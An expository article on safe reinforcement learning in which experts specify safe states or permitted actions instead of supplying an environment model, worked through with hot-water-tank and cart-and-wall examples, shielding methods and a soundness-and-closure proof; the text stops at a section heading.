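# Safe reinforcement learning without an environment model: learning from expert specifications of safe states and actions

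## Background: reinforcement learning, environment models and safety during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many attempts the agent comes to favour actions that earn more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games, steer robots and control voltage in power grids. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that certain outcomes, such as a collision or an overdose, stay rare or never happen, even when allowing them would earn more reward. One family of methods does this by asking a domain expert which situations or actions are safe. The agent then learns under the expert's instructions, without a model of how its environment works.

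### The decision process and how an agent learns in it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) uses a hot-water tank as an example. The tank holds 100 litres. Water leaves at 0 to 1 litre per second, and enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand. The agent controls the valve and should learn to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

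Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$ (for the tank, the water level, the valve setting and how long the valve has had it);
- a set of actions $A$ (open, close);
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $r(s,a)$ (here, minus the energy used in that second);
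- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ on, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, and the agent must find a policy with the highest expected return. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent gets it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting slightly favors getting the reward sooner.

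Most of the methods in this field estimate a Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards, and $Q^*$ is the same quantity for the best possible policy. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning approaches $Q^*$ by correcting a table of estimates after every step:

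$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent values closing the valve at 60 litres at $-20$ (values are negative because the reward is minus the energy used). It closes the valve, uses 2 units of energy, and reaches a state whose best action it values at $-15$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate is $-20 + 0.1 \times [-2 + 0.9 \times (-15) + 20] = -19.55$. The estimate rises slightly because the step went better than expected. With step sizes that shrink over time and sufficient exploration, the estimates converge to $Q^*$, as *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. For large or continuous state spaces, a table of estimates is impractical, so a neural network is used instead.

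Policy-gradient methods skip the detour through a table and adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters $\theta$, typically the weights of a neural network, and the agent moves them in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$. The policy gradient theorem, in the form that *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives, supplies that direction:

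$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_\theta}}\left[\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $d^{\pi_\theta}$ is the discounted distribution of the states that the policy visits. Following the gradient makes an action more likely in proportion to how well it turns out. The formula contains no derivative of the transition probabilities. The environment enters through the states the agent visits and the returns it collects, and the agent can sample both by acting. For this reason, *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits the theorem with making model-free learning possible.

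### Environment models

An environment model predicts the next state from a state and an action. It may be an exact table of $P$, a set of physical equations, a simulator that the agent can query, or a neural network fitted to data. With an exact model and a small number of states, dynamic programming can compute the best policy before the agent acts. Learning is model-free when the agent uses only transitions it has experienced and neither receives nor builds a model. Q-learning and the policy gradient are both model-free.

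Many tasks have no usable environment model. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, give the example of a robot carrying a load whose mass distribution nobody has measured. Sensors also add noise, and other people and vehicles follow plans that the robot cannot see. An engineer can still write a model, but then has to test whether it is right. The agent can also learn a model from data, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that collecting the data requires exploration, which is itself dangerous.

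Most published experiments run in a simulator, but a method still counts as model-free if the agent only experiences the simulated steps and cannot query the outcome of an action before taking it. The term "model-free" also often describes only the learning algorithm. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that combine a model-free learner with a safety check that uses a model of the dynamics. These combinations are not model-free in the stricter sense, which applies to the whole method.

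### Harm during training

An agent that learns from the transitions it experiences has to cause harm to learn about it. Suppose the tank stands at 99 litres, the agent values opening the valve at $-20$ and closing it at $-30$, and an overflow gives a reward of $-100$ and ends the run. If the agent opens the valve and the tank overflows, its estimate for opening drops to $-20 + 0.1 \times (-100 + 20) = -28$, which is still higher than $-30$. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will therefore cause a second overflow, which lowers the estimate to $-35.2$, before it prefers to close the valve. Overflows can continue even after that, because an exploring agent keeps trying actions with low estimates. The convergence result for tabular Q-learning requires "sufficient exploration", which means trying every action in every state again and again.

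Mistakes during training are harmless in a simulated tank, but not in the cases collected in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025). A robot arm that exceeds its torque limit once may be permanently damaged, too high a dose of radiation or of a drug injures a patient, and excess pressure in a chemical plant can cause an explosion.

Safety during training and safety of the finished policy are therefore separate goals, and a method can achieve one without the other. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent steers a delivery drone across a grid while a second drone tries to hit it. An agent with no protection eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as a protected one, but it crashed many times during training, while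 the protected agent never crashed. Conversely, an agent that trains with a safety mechanism may never learn to avoid the actions that the mechanism blocks, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep their mechanism running after training ends.

The two goals can also conflict. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that cautious exploration may keep the agent from finding a faster and safer route, since an action that looks risky only because the agent knows little about it can turn out to be safe. The paper accepts that some violations during training may be unavoidable when the dynamics are unknown, and aims to keep their number low.

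### How strong a guarantee

Safety guarantees vary in strength. Let the cost $c(s,a)$ be 1 when an action leads into an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The formulas below are slightly simplified from *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024).

- A hard guarantee excludes violations at every step: $\Pr[c(s_t,a_t) = 0] = 1$ for all $t$.
- A high-probability guarantee limits the chance that a run contains any violation at all: $\Pr[\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}] \le \delta$.
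- An in-expectation guarantee limits the average cost of a run: $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$.

The last of these is weaker than it may look. With no discounting and $d = 0.1$, a policy that commits one violation in every tenth run meets the limit. So does one that commits ten violations in every hundredth run and none in the others, because both average 0.1 violations per run. The limit does keep the chance of any violation in a run to at most 10%, since that chance never exceeds the expected number of violations. Discounting loosens this bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so a policy could violate at that step in 27% of runs and still meet the limit.

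For high-probability guarantees, limiting the risk of each action does not necessarily limit the risk of the whole run, as Könighofer and colleagues show with a small example. An agent must take four steps, and at each one it can choose a safe action or a risky action that leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The total risk must be at most 0.1. A safety mechanism that allows any action after which this requirement could still be met, counting only the risks that lie ahead, will allow the risky action every time. An agent that always takes the risky action will meet disaster with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34%.

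How strict a safety constraint needs to be depends on how serious a violation would be. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, and softer ones for exploration in simulation or for violations the system can recover from, such as briefly going too fast. The review adds that hard constraints need accurate models. This requirement is a serious obstacle when no model is available.

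### Three sources of safety

Safety can be included in the objective. A constrained Markov decision process adds the cost function $c$ and a budget $d$ to a Markov decision process. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost $J_c$ stays within $d$. Algorithms usually do this by penalising violations. The agent maximises $r - \lambda c$, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training: $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda$ never falls below zero. If the budget is 0.1 overflows per run, the current policy averages 0.5 and $\eta$ is 10, the penalty for each overflow rises by 4. Once the average falls below the budget, the penalty decreases again.

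This method is attractive because it needs no environment model, but it raises the penalty for violations only in response to those the agent has already caused. Krasowski and colleagues observe that methods of this kind can be unsafe during training, especially at the start, and usually settle on a safer policy without any formal guarantee. *ProSh* (2025) makes the same criticism of the standard penalty-adjusting algorithms and extends it to their final policy. These risks may be acceptable for a robot in a simulator, but not for a patient.

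A shield is a component that sits between the agent and the environment and blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. In the classical version, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced to reinforcement learning, engineers compute the shield in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment that covers everything the real environment might do. The computation treats the task as a game in which the environment is an opponent trying to cause a violation. It starts with the set of unsafe states and works backwards, repeatedly adding every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set. When there are no more states to add, the states outside the set are those from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those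 states.

For the tank, the game has 602 states and the computation took less than a second. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Under the three-second rule, an open valve may let in 2 litres per second for three seconds while nothing flows out, and those 6 litres could take the level past 99, the highest that the formal specification accepts. The model lets the shield look ahead in this way and act well before an overflow. In the experiments, shielded agents also tended to learn faster. On the tank, both shielded and unshielded agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In a driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended.

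This is a hard guarantee, but only if the model is accurate. If the inlet can deliver 3 litres per second, 93 is the wrong number. Later work still depends on a model, but in a different form. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the safety-relevant dynamics are known, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model with explicit uncertainty from data and guarantees safety with high confidence.

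Alshiekh and colleagues concede that their approach needs an "approximate model of when which action is unsafe", and argue that this need is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state. But knowing which actions are unsafe in which states requires less than knowing how the environment changes, and a person may know the first without being able to write down the second. An expert specification can therefore provide this knowledge without an environment model. In *Safety through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) have the user describe the unsafe actions directly, in terms of features of the state. If the agent proposes an action that the description covers, the shield substitutes another. They also explain that the description should concern actions because the shield can look up a proposed action in a list of unsafe ones, but would have to predict the next state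 to use a list of safe states.

A heating engineer could write the tank's rule by hand, forbidding the agent to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The agent would then behave near the top of the tank just as it does under the computed shield, but the machine would not need the game, its 602 states or a model. The engineer would have done the looking ahead instead, and the shield cannot check the result. Politowicz and colleagues say that their shields are correct by definition, which is true in the sense that a shield blocks every action on its list. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for systems with a verified model of the safety-relevant dynamics. These positions are compatible, because Politowicz and colleagues take the list as given, while Krasowski and colleagues require proof that it is right. If the engineer writes 96 instead of 93, the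 shield will enforce 96, and an agent that opens the valve at 96 litres can raise the total to 102 litres, above the tank's 100-litre capacity, without breaking the rule.

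## Safe states, safe actions and recoverable states

Suppose an agent without a shield opens the valve of the hot-water tank at 97 litres. One second later the tank may hold 99 litres, and nothing has gone wrong yet. But the valve must stay open for another two seconds, and if nobody draws water in that time, the tank will overflow whatever the agent does. An expert listing the tank's safe states would have to know whether to include 99 litres with a newly opened valve.

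### Three definitions

The expert first identifies $S_{\text{unsafe}}$, the set of states in which harm has occurred. All other states are safe, so $S_{\text{safe}} = S \setminus S_{\text{unsafe}}$. Anyone can classify a state this way by looking at that state alone. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot, which has fallen if it is lying on the ground rather than standing on its feet.

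An action is safe in a state if the next state is certain to be safe. When every action has exactly one outcome $\tau(s,a)$, Politowicz and colleagues define the set of safe actions as

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \tau(s,a) \in S_{\text{safe}}\}.$$

For stochastic environments, *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state, that is, whenever $P(s' \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,a) > 0$. Both definitions contain the transition function. A complete list of safe states is therefore not enough to determine which actions are safe, because two environments can share the list and differ in where each action leads.

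A state is recoverable if it is safe and some policy can avoid harm from there for ever:

$$S_{\text{rec}} = \{s : \text{for some } \pi,\ \Pr\nolimits_\pi[s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \mid s_0 = s] = 1\}.$$

A safe state outside this set is irrecoverable. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car has not hit anything, but full braking will not stop it in time. The expert decides what counts as harm, which fixes the unsafe set. The dynamics then determine which states are recoverable, as *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out.

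Papers define these terms differently. Sue and colleagues reserve "safe" for recoverable states. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, count irrecoverable states as unsafe. Eisele and colleagues call recoverable states "viable" and complain that the literature uses "safe states" inconsistently. This matters in practice because a method that requires "the set of safe states" from the user may need something an engineer can write down in a minute or the hardest quantity to determine in the problem.

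### A cart and a wall

A small example shows how the three notions differ. A cart runs along a track towards a wall. Its state is its distance $d$ to the wall and its speed $v$, both whole numbers. At each step the agent changes the speed by $+1$, $0$ or $-1$, and the cart then moves by its new speed $v'$, so its new distance is $d' = d - v'$. The cart cannot reverse, so braking at speed 0 leaves its speed at 0. It can touch the wall at $d = 0$ without harm, but it crashes if a move would make $d$ negative. The safe states are those with $d \ge 0$.

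A cart that brakes as hard as it can from speed $v$ moves $v-1$, then $v-2$, and so on down to 0. Its stopping distance is

$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 + 0 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

No other sequence of actions does better, because after $k$ steps the speed cannot be below $v-k$. A state is therefore recoverable exactly when $d \ge v(v-1)/2$.

When $d = 5$ and $v = 3$, the cart needs a distance of 3 to stop and has 5, so the state is recoverable. The three actions lead to the following states.

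| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed to stop | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate ($+1$) | 4 | 1 | 6 | Safe, irrecoverable |
| Coast ($0$) | 3 | 2 | 3 | Safe, irrecoverable |
| Brake ($-1$) | 2 | 3 | 1 | Recoverable |

If the agent accelerates, the cart has only 1 left to go. Even the hardest braking at the next step still moves it 3, so it crashes. If the agent coasts and then brakes, the cart moves 2 on the braking step and reaches the wall at speed 2. Braking again lowers its speed only to 1, so it hits the wall. If the agent brakes immediately, it can brake again to speed 1 and then to 0, and the cart stops 2 short of the wall.

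All three actions are safe by the definition above, since each leads to a state with $d \ge 0$, but only braking keeps the cart recoverable. A shield that allowed exactly the actions in $A_{\text{safe}}$ would let the agent coast. At the next step it would allow only braking, and at the step after that no action would be safe. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, writing that shields can guarantee safety only for a single step. They mention a driver who turns too late to overcome the vehicle's momentum. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, where a car accelerates towards a green traffic light. Accelerating is safe at the time, but when the light turns red the car may be too close to stop.

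Once the cart is in an irrecoverable state at speed $v$, it crashes within $v-1$ steps, because even with the hardest braking it would by then have travelled farther than the distance it had left. Thomas and colleagues assume that the tasks they study also have a limit on the delay before a crash. An agent that can predict that many steps ahead can then detect every unavoidable crash in advance. Their agent makes these predictions by learning a model of the dynamics and simulating ten steps with it. Without a model, the expert has to look ahead instead, as in the tank example.

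### From recoverability to a rule about actions

The expert can do it by permitting an action only if the state it leads to is recoverable. The new distance is $d - v'$ and the new stopping distance is $v'(v'-1)/2$, so the condition is

$$d - v' \ge \frac{v'(v'-1)}{2}, \qquad\text{or, after adding } v' \text{ to both sides,}\qquad d \ge \frac{v'(v'+1)}{2}.$$

At $d = 5$ and $v = 3$, accelerating would need a distance of 10, coasting 6 and braking 3, so the rule permits only braking.

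In this form the rule still contains a small prediction, the next speed $v'$. Replacing it by $v+1$, $v$ and $v-1$ removes even that:

- accelerate only if $d \ge (v+1)(v+2)/2$;
- coast only if $d \ge v(v+1)/2$;
- brake only if $d \ge v(v-1)/2$.

The shield now reads two numbers from the current state and compares them with a threshold. It never calculates where the cart will be.

Engineers use the same construction for real vehicles. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, treat a train at position $x$ with speed $v$ that must stop before a point $e$. Its brakes slow it at rate $B$, so it can still stop in time if $x + v^2/2B \le e$. The controller makes a decision at least every $T$ seconds, and it may accelerate at rate $A$ only if

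$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for the full $T$ seconds, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it has reached. The corresponding terms for the cart are $v'$ and $v'(v'-1)/2$.

### Why a sound and closed specification prevents every violation

$A_{\text{perm}}(s)$ is the set of actions that a specification permits in state $s$. The specification is sound if no permitted action can lead immediately to harm. It is closed if the starting state and every state the agent can reach from it by permitted actions each have at least one permitted action.

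The cart's rule has both properties. It is sound because $v'(v'+1)/2$ is at least $v'$ for every whole number $v'$, so a permitted move never exceeds the distance left. It is closed because a permitted action leaves the cart with $d' \ge v'(v'-1)/2$, which is exactly when the rule permits braking at the next step.

A specification can be sound without being closed, or closed without being sound. The rule "permit any move that fits in the distance left", $d \ge v'$, is sound but not closed. It lets the cart accelerate from $d = 5$, $v = 3$ to $d = 1$, $v = 4$, where even braking needs a distance of 3. A rule that permits every action is closed but not sound, and it is useless because it rules out no unsafe actions.

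Suppose a specification is sound and closed, and a shield enforces it at every step. If the agent starts in a safe state with at least one permitted action, no violation ever happens. The proof is by induction on $t$, with the hypothesis that the state $s_t$ is safe and has a permitted action.

1. At $t = 0$ the claim is true by assumption.
2. Suppose it is true at time $t$. The shield can find a permitted action because there is one, and it lets only a permitted action through. Since the specification is sound, $s_{t+1}$ is safe. The agent has reached $s_{t+1}$ by permitted actions alone, so, since the specification is closed, $s_{t+1}$ has a permitted action too. The claim is therefore true at time $t+1$, and so at every later time.

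The proof does not depend on rewards, Q-values or how the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so the cart does not crash even if the agent explores at random, learns badly or learns nothing. The cart may also make no progress, since a cart that never moves satisfies the rule. Feng and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove that their train is safe. They look for a condition that is true at the start, implies safety and stays true after every control cycle. For the train, the stopping condition $x + v^2/2B \le e$ meets these requirements.

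If a specification is sound and closed, an agent that takes only permitted actions will avoid harm forever from any state it visits. Those states are therefore recoverable, so an expert who writes such a specification also marks out a set of recoverable states, perhaps without realising it.

It need not be the whole set. Suppose the cart starts at rest, at least 1 from the wall, and the expert always permits braking but permits the other actions only if $v' \le 1$ and $d \ge 2$. The cart then never exceeds speed 1 and must brake once it is less than 2 from the wall. The rule is sound and closed, and the expert can verify this knowing only that the brakes can stop the cart from speed 1 within a distance of 1. However, the cart moves more slowly than it could under the full braking rule, which permits a speed of 4 at a distance of 10.

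### Testing the premises

The proof depends on all of its premises, including that the shield acts at every step and receives the correct state. Suppose the cart is at $d = 5$, $v = 3$. If someone switches the shield off for a single step and the agent coasts, the cart reaches $d = 2$, $v = 3$ and will crash. Turning the shield back on does not help, because the proof does not cover starting from that state. If the shield stays on but the distance sensor reads 6 instead of 5, the rule permits coasting, which leads to the same crash.

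Soundness and closure are the premises most likely to fail, because both are claims about how the cart behaves. Suppose the brakes are worn, so that braking reduces speed by only half a unit per step. The expert isn't told, and the shield keeps its three thresholds.

At $d = 5$, $v = 3$ the rule permits braking, for which it requires a distance of 3. The speed falls to 2.5 instead of 2, and the cart is 2.5 from the wall. The rule permits braking again, since the threshold at this speed is 1.875. The speed falls to 2 and the distance to 0.5. The agent has followed the rule so far, but even braking now requires a distance of 1, so no action is permitted. If the agent brakes anyway, the cart moves 1.5 and hits the wall. With these brakes the cart needs a distance of 7.5 to stop from speed 3, so its starting state was already unrecoverable, although $S_{\text{safe}}$ is unchanged. The set of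 recoverable states has shrunk, but the expert's rule still describes the old set.

The expert can protect against this by writing the rule for the weakest brakes the cart might have. With half-strength brakes the condition becomes $d \ge v'(2v'+1)/2$, which permits a speed of 2.5 at a distance of 10, rather than 4 under the original rule. If the brakes are in fact good, the cart is slower than it needs to be. Feng and colleagues try to keep this slowdown from being permanent. In a second version of the train, the relation between commanded and actual acceleration is unknown, and the shield starts from cautious bounds on it and relaxes them as measurements come in. The creeping rule needs no change for worn brakes, because at half strength they still stop the cart from speed 1 within a distance of 0.5.

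Random failures make recoverability harder to define. Suppose the brakes are at full strength but fail to respond one time in ten, leaving the speed as it was. Strictly, no moving cart is then recoverable, because a long enough run of failures will carry it into the wall from any distance. In practice, a cart far from the wall is in little danger. From $d = 5$, $v = 3$, an agent that always brakes stops in time with probability 0.88. To allow for random disturbances, Eisele and colleagues weaken the definition, calling a state viable if some policy keeps the system safe for $T$ steps with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Over a horizon long enough for the cart to stop, the state $d = 5$, $v = 3$ is viable at $\delta = 0.15$ but not at $\delta = 0.1$. This definition requires choosing $T$ and $\delta$ as well as the unsafe set.

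### What "without a model" means

Neither the cart's shield nor its agent has a model, but the thresholds are correct only because the expert knew how the cart brakes. Researchers disagree about whether such knowledge counts as a model, and the answer affects how strong a claim of safety "without a model" is.

The case for calling these methods model-free rests partly on formal definitions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than the full model. Suppose the cart can be at distances from 0 to 100 and speeds from 0 to 10, which gives 1,111 states. A table of permitted actions has 3,333 yes-or-no entries, while a full table of transition probabilities has about 3.7 million, so the specification easily meets the definition. However, some models meet it too. When every action has a single outcome,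 a table of next states, which is plainly a model, also has only 3,333 entries.

*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018) criticises the memory test on other grounds: the test was designed for tabular algorithms and gives little insight into those that use function approximation. The paper instead defines an algorithm as model-free if it accesses states only through the values of a fixed set of functions of state and action. A specification can belong to that set because it is itself a function of state and action, with the value 1 for permitted and 0 for forbidden. Both definitions concern what the algorithm stores or sees, not how the person who supplied the function came to know it.

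Anisimov and colleagues base their method on the observation that engineers can often specify forbidden state-action pairs even when nobody knows the transition dynamics. A driver who has stopped at the same station a thousand times can say where to start braking without being able to write an equation of motion. A list of permitted actions also contains less information than a model, because different models can permit the same actions. If the cart's motor fails to respond to one acceleration command in ten, the transition probabilities change, but the permitted actions do not, because the expert must still allow for the command working. Soundness and closure depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. Even the set of possible transitions is hard to learn from data alone. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes an experiment in which the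 shield has to learn this set, and the user supplies a minimum transition probability instead of the set itself.

The opposing case begins with the definition of a safe action, which refers to the next state. Whether a label is correct therefore depends on the dynamics, even if the label came from habit or accident records. This is even more true of recoverability. Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer only which states count as violations, not which are recoverable, because the latter "would require knowledge of the system dynamics". Ascari and colleagues note that a shield's logical rules could cover several steps if their author wrote the future transitions into them, but the author would then need to know the dynamics. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires only a reduced version of the decision process that keeps the safety-relevant information, but concedes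 that knowing even this much is a strong assumption, one that most shielding methods make. The cart's thresholds come from such a reduced version, which includes distance and speed but omits the cargo.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) helps show how much of a model a rule of behaviour can contain. It considers agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and proves that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can reconstruct the transition probabilities from its choices. If the agent succeeds as often as possible on goals of up to 51 sub-goals, the error on a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.1. The paper also proves that the policy gives no useful information about the transition probabilities if the agent is optimal only at goals it must reach in the next step. A specification fits neither case, because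 it takes later steps into account but serves only the goal of avoiding harm. The braking rule does reveal the cart's stopping distance at every speed. Someone who knew what the thresholds were for could work out the strength of the brakes from them, but not how often the motor ignores a command.

"Without an environment model" best describes the learner and its shield, since the expert has at least the part of a model that bears on safety. "Model-free" also covers two different arrangements. Sue and colleagues use it for a safety filter that uses its own transitions, some of which end in harm, to learn which states are recoverable. The cart's agent doesn't need to cause any harm to learn this, because the expert supplies that information.

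Leaving the model with the expert can delay the detection of faults, a drawback that the formal definitions do not capture. When the worn brakes first act, at $d = 5$ and $v = 3$, a model of the cart would predict a distance of 3 and a speed of 2. The cart's actual distance and speed are both 2.5, and a shield that compared these values with the prediction could raise the alarm two steps before the crash. A shield that has only a list of permitted actions has no prediction to compare with the observation. It can detect the problem only one step later, when the cart reaches a state with no permitted action and the crash can no longer be prevented.

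## Hand-written rules about permitted actions

The cart's braking rule determines which actions are permitted, and the shield enforces it. The shield can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. These two methods lead to different behaviour even with the same rule and agent.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose the cart is at a distance of 8 from the wall and moving at speed 3. In this state, the rule permits coasting and braking but not accelerating. The agent's policy currently assigns a probability of 0.5 to accelerating, 0.3 to coasting and 0.2 to braking.

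Masking sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the others until they sum to 1 again. Let $\varphi(s,a)$ be 1 if the rule permits action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it does not. Krasowski and colleagues then write the masked policy as

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in A_{\text{perm}}(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Coasting now has probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and braking 0.4.

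In replacement, the agent may pick any action, and a backup policy substitutes another only if the rules forbid the first. The substitute need not resemble the original. It may be a random permitted action or a fixed fail-safe such as braking.

Projection substitutes the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a \in A_{\text{perm}}(s)} \text{dist}(a, \hat a).$$

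For the cart, the permitted action nearest to accelerating is coasting.

| Method | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement, random backup | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement, always brake | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The cart is equally safe in the last four rows, because the proof for sound and closed specifications requires only that every executed action be permitted. The methods require different information from the expert: a mask requires the complete set of permitted actions in the current state, while replacement requires only whether the proposed action is permitted and one alternative known to be permitted. This makes replacement practical when there is little time to decide. Projection requires a meaningful distance between actions, which may not exist for a list of drugs, for example.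 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly suggests masks for discrete actions and projection for continuous ones.

Projection also hides information from the agent. If a car may turn its wheels by at most 10 degrees, proposals of 12, 20 and 40 degrees all become 10 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that 12 was nearly right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing. Krasowski and colleagues propose a continuous form of masking that avoids it by scaling the whole range of actions to fit the permitted range. If a valve runs from 0 to 100 and the rule permits 20 to 80, a command of 100 becomes 80 and one of 90 becomes 74. Their formula works only if both ranges have the same centre, as they do here.

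Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods with five learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. None of the methods allowed a violation, and replacement, the simplest, earned the highest reward on average. The ranking may well hold for hand-written rules, since the methods use $\varphi$ in the same way wherever it comes from, but the absence of violations is not guaranteed, because $\varphi$ in these experiments came from a verified model.

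### The permissibility shield

The shield that Politowicz and colleagues propose uses replacement with a rule the user writes by hand. It grew out of a method for speeding up learning, which calls an action non-permissible if it cannot lead to the best possible return. An agent loses nothing by never trying such an action. To bring unsafe actions under the same heading, the paper assumes that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, meaning the current run of the task:

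$$\text{for all } a \in A_{\text{unsafe}}(s):\quad r(s,a) = r_{\min} \ \text{ and } \ \tau(s,a) \text{ is a final state.}$$

The paper concludes from this that unsafe actions can never be optimal, so one list can hold both unsafe actions and merely useless ones.

Giving failure the lowest reward in the task does not always make the best policy safe. On the hot-water tank, an overflow gives a reward of $-100$ and ends the run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that keeps the tank safe but uses 2 units of energy every second has a return of $-2/(1-0.99) = -200$. If no safe policy does much better, the best policy is to overflow at once. The assumption works in the paper's three experiments because ordinary steps there never earn a negative reward. In other tasks, the designer also has to make the penalty for failure larger than the total penalty the agent could avoid by failing early.

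The first experiment is CartPole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts by 12 degrees or the cart moves 2.4 units from the centre. When the pole leans more than 3 degrees and is still falling, the rule forbids the push that would move the cart out from under the pole, and the backup policy makes the other push.

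This is the rule as the paper describes it in words. The formula printed below the description forbids pushing left when the angle is below $-3$ degrees and falling. In Gym, the software the experiment used, a negative angle means the pole leans left, and pushing left would catch it. The experiment presumably used the rule in the text, but a shield would have enforced the printed formula just as strictly.

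In the lane-keeping task, set in a driving simulator, the rule forbids steering towards the nearer edge of the road once the car is more than halfway from the centre to that edge, and the backup policy reverses the steering. In FlappyBird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, the agent may not flap when the bird is above the next gap and must flap when it is below.

| Task | Episodes to converge with the shield | Without the shield |
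|---|---|---|
| CartPole | about 200 | not converged after 500 |
| Lane keeping | 40 | many more |
| FlappyBird | 1,550 | 1,750 |

The figures come from five runs of each method. The seemingly small saving on FlappyBird amounted to more than 20 hours of computing. Politowicz and colleagues also report better final results than with two other shields, one computed in advance in the manner of Alshiekh and colleagues and one that simulates the future with a given model. The paper acknowledges that the incomplete safety definitions hurt the performance of both, so the comparison is little guide to how they would perform with complete ones. The precomputed shield also credited rewards to the action the agent had proposed instead of the one it executed. On FlappyBird, the agent learned fastest with the model-based shield, though its score levelled off at a lower value.

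The numbers measure how quickly the agents learned to earn reward. The paper's only evidence on safety is a single test run of each method's best policy, and it doesn't report how many failures occurred during training.

### How far "guaranteed correctness" goes

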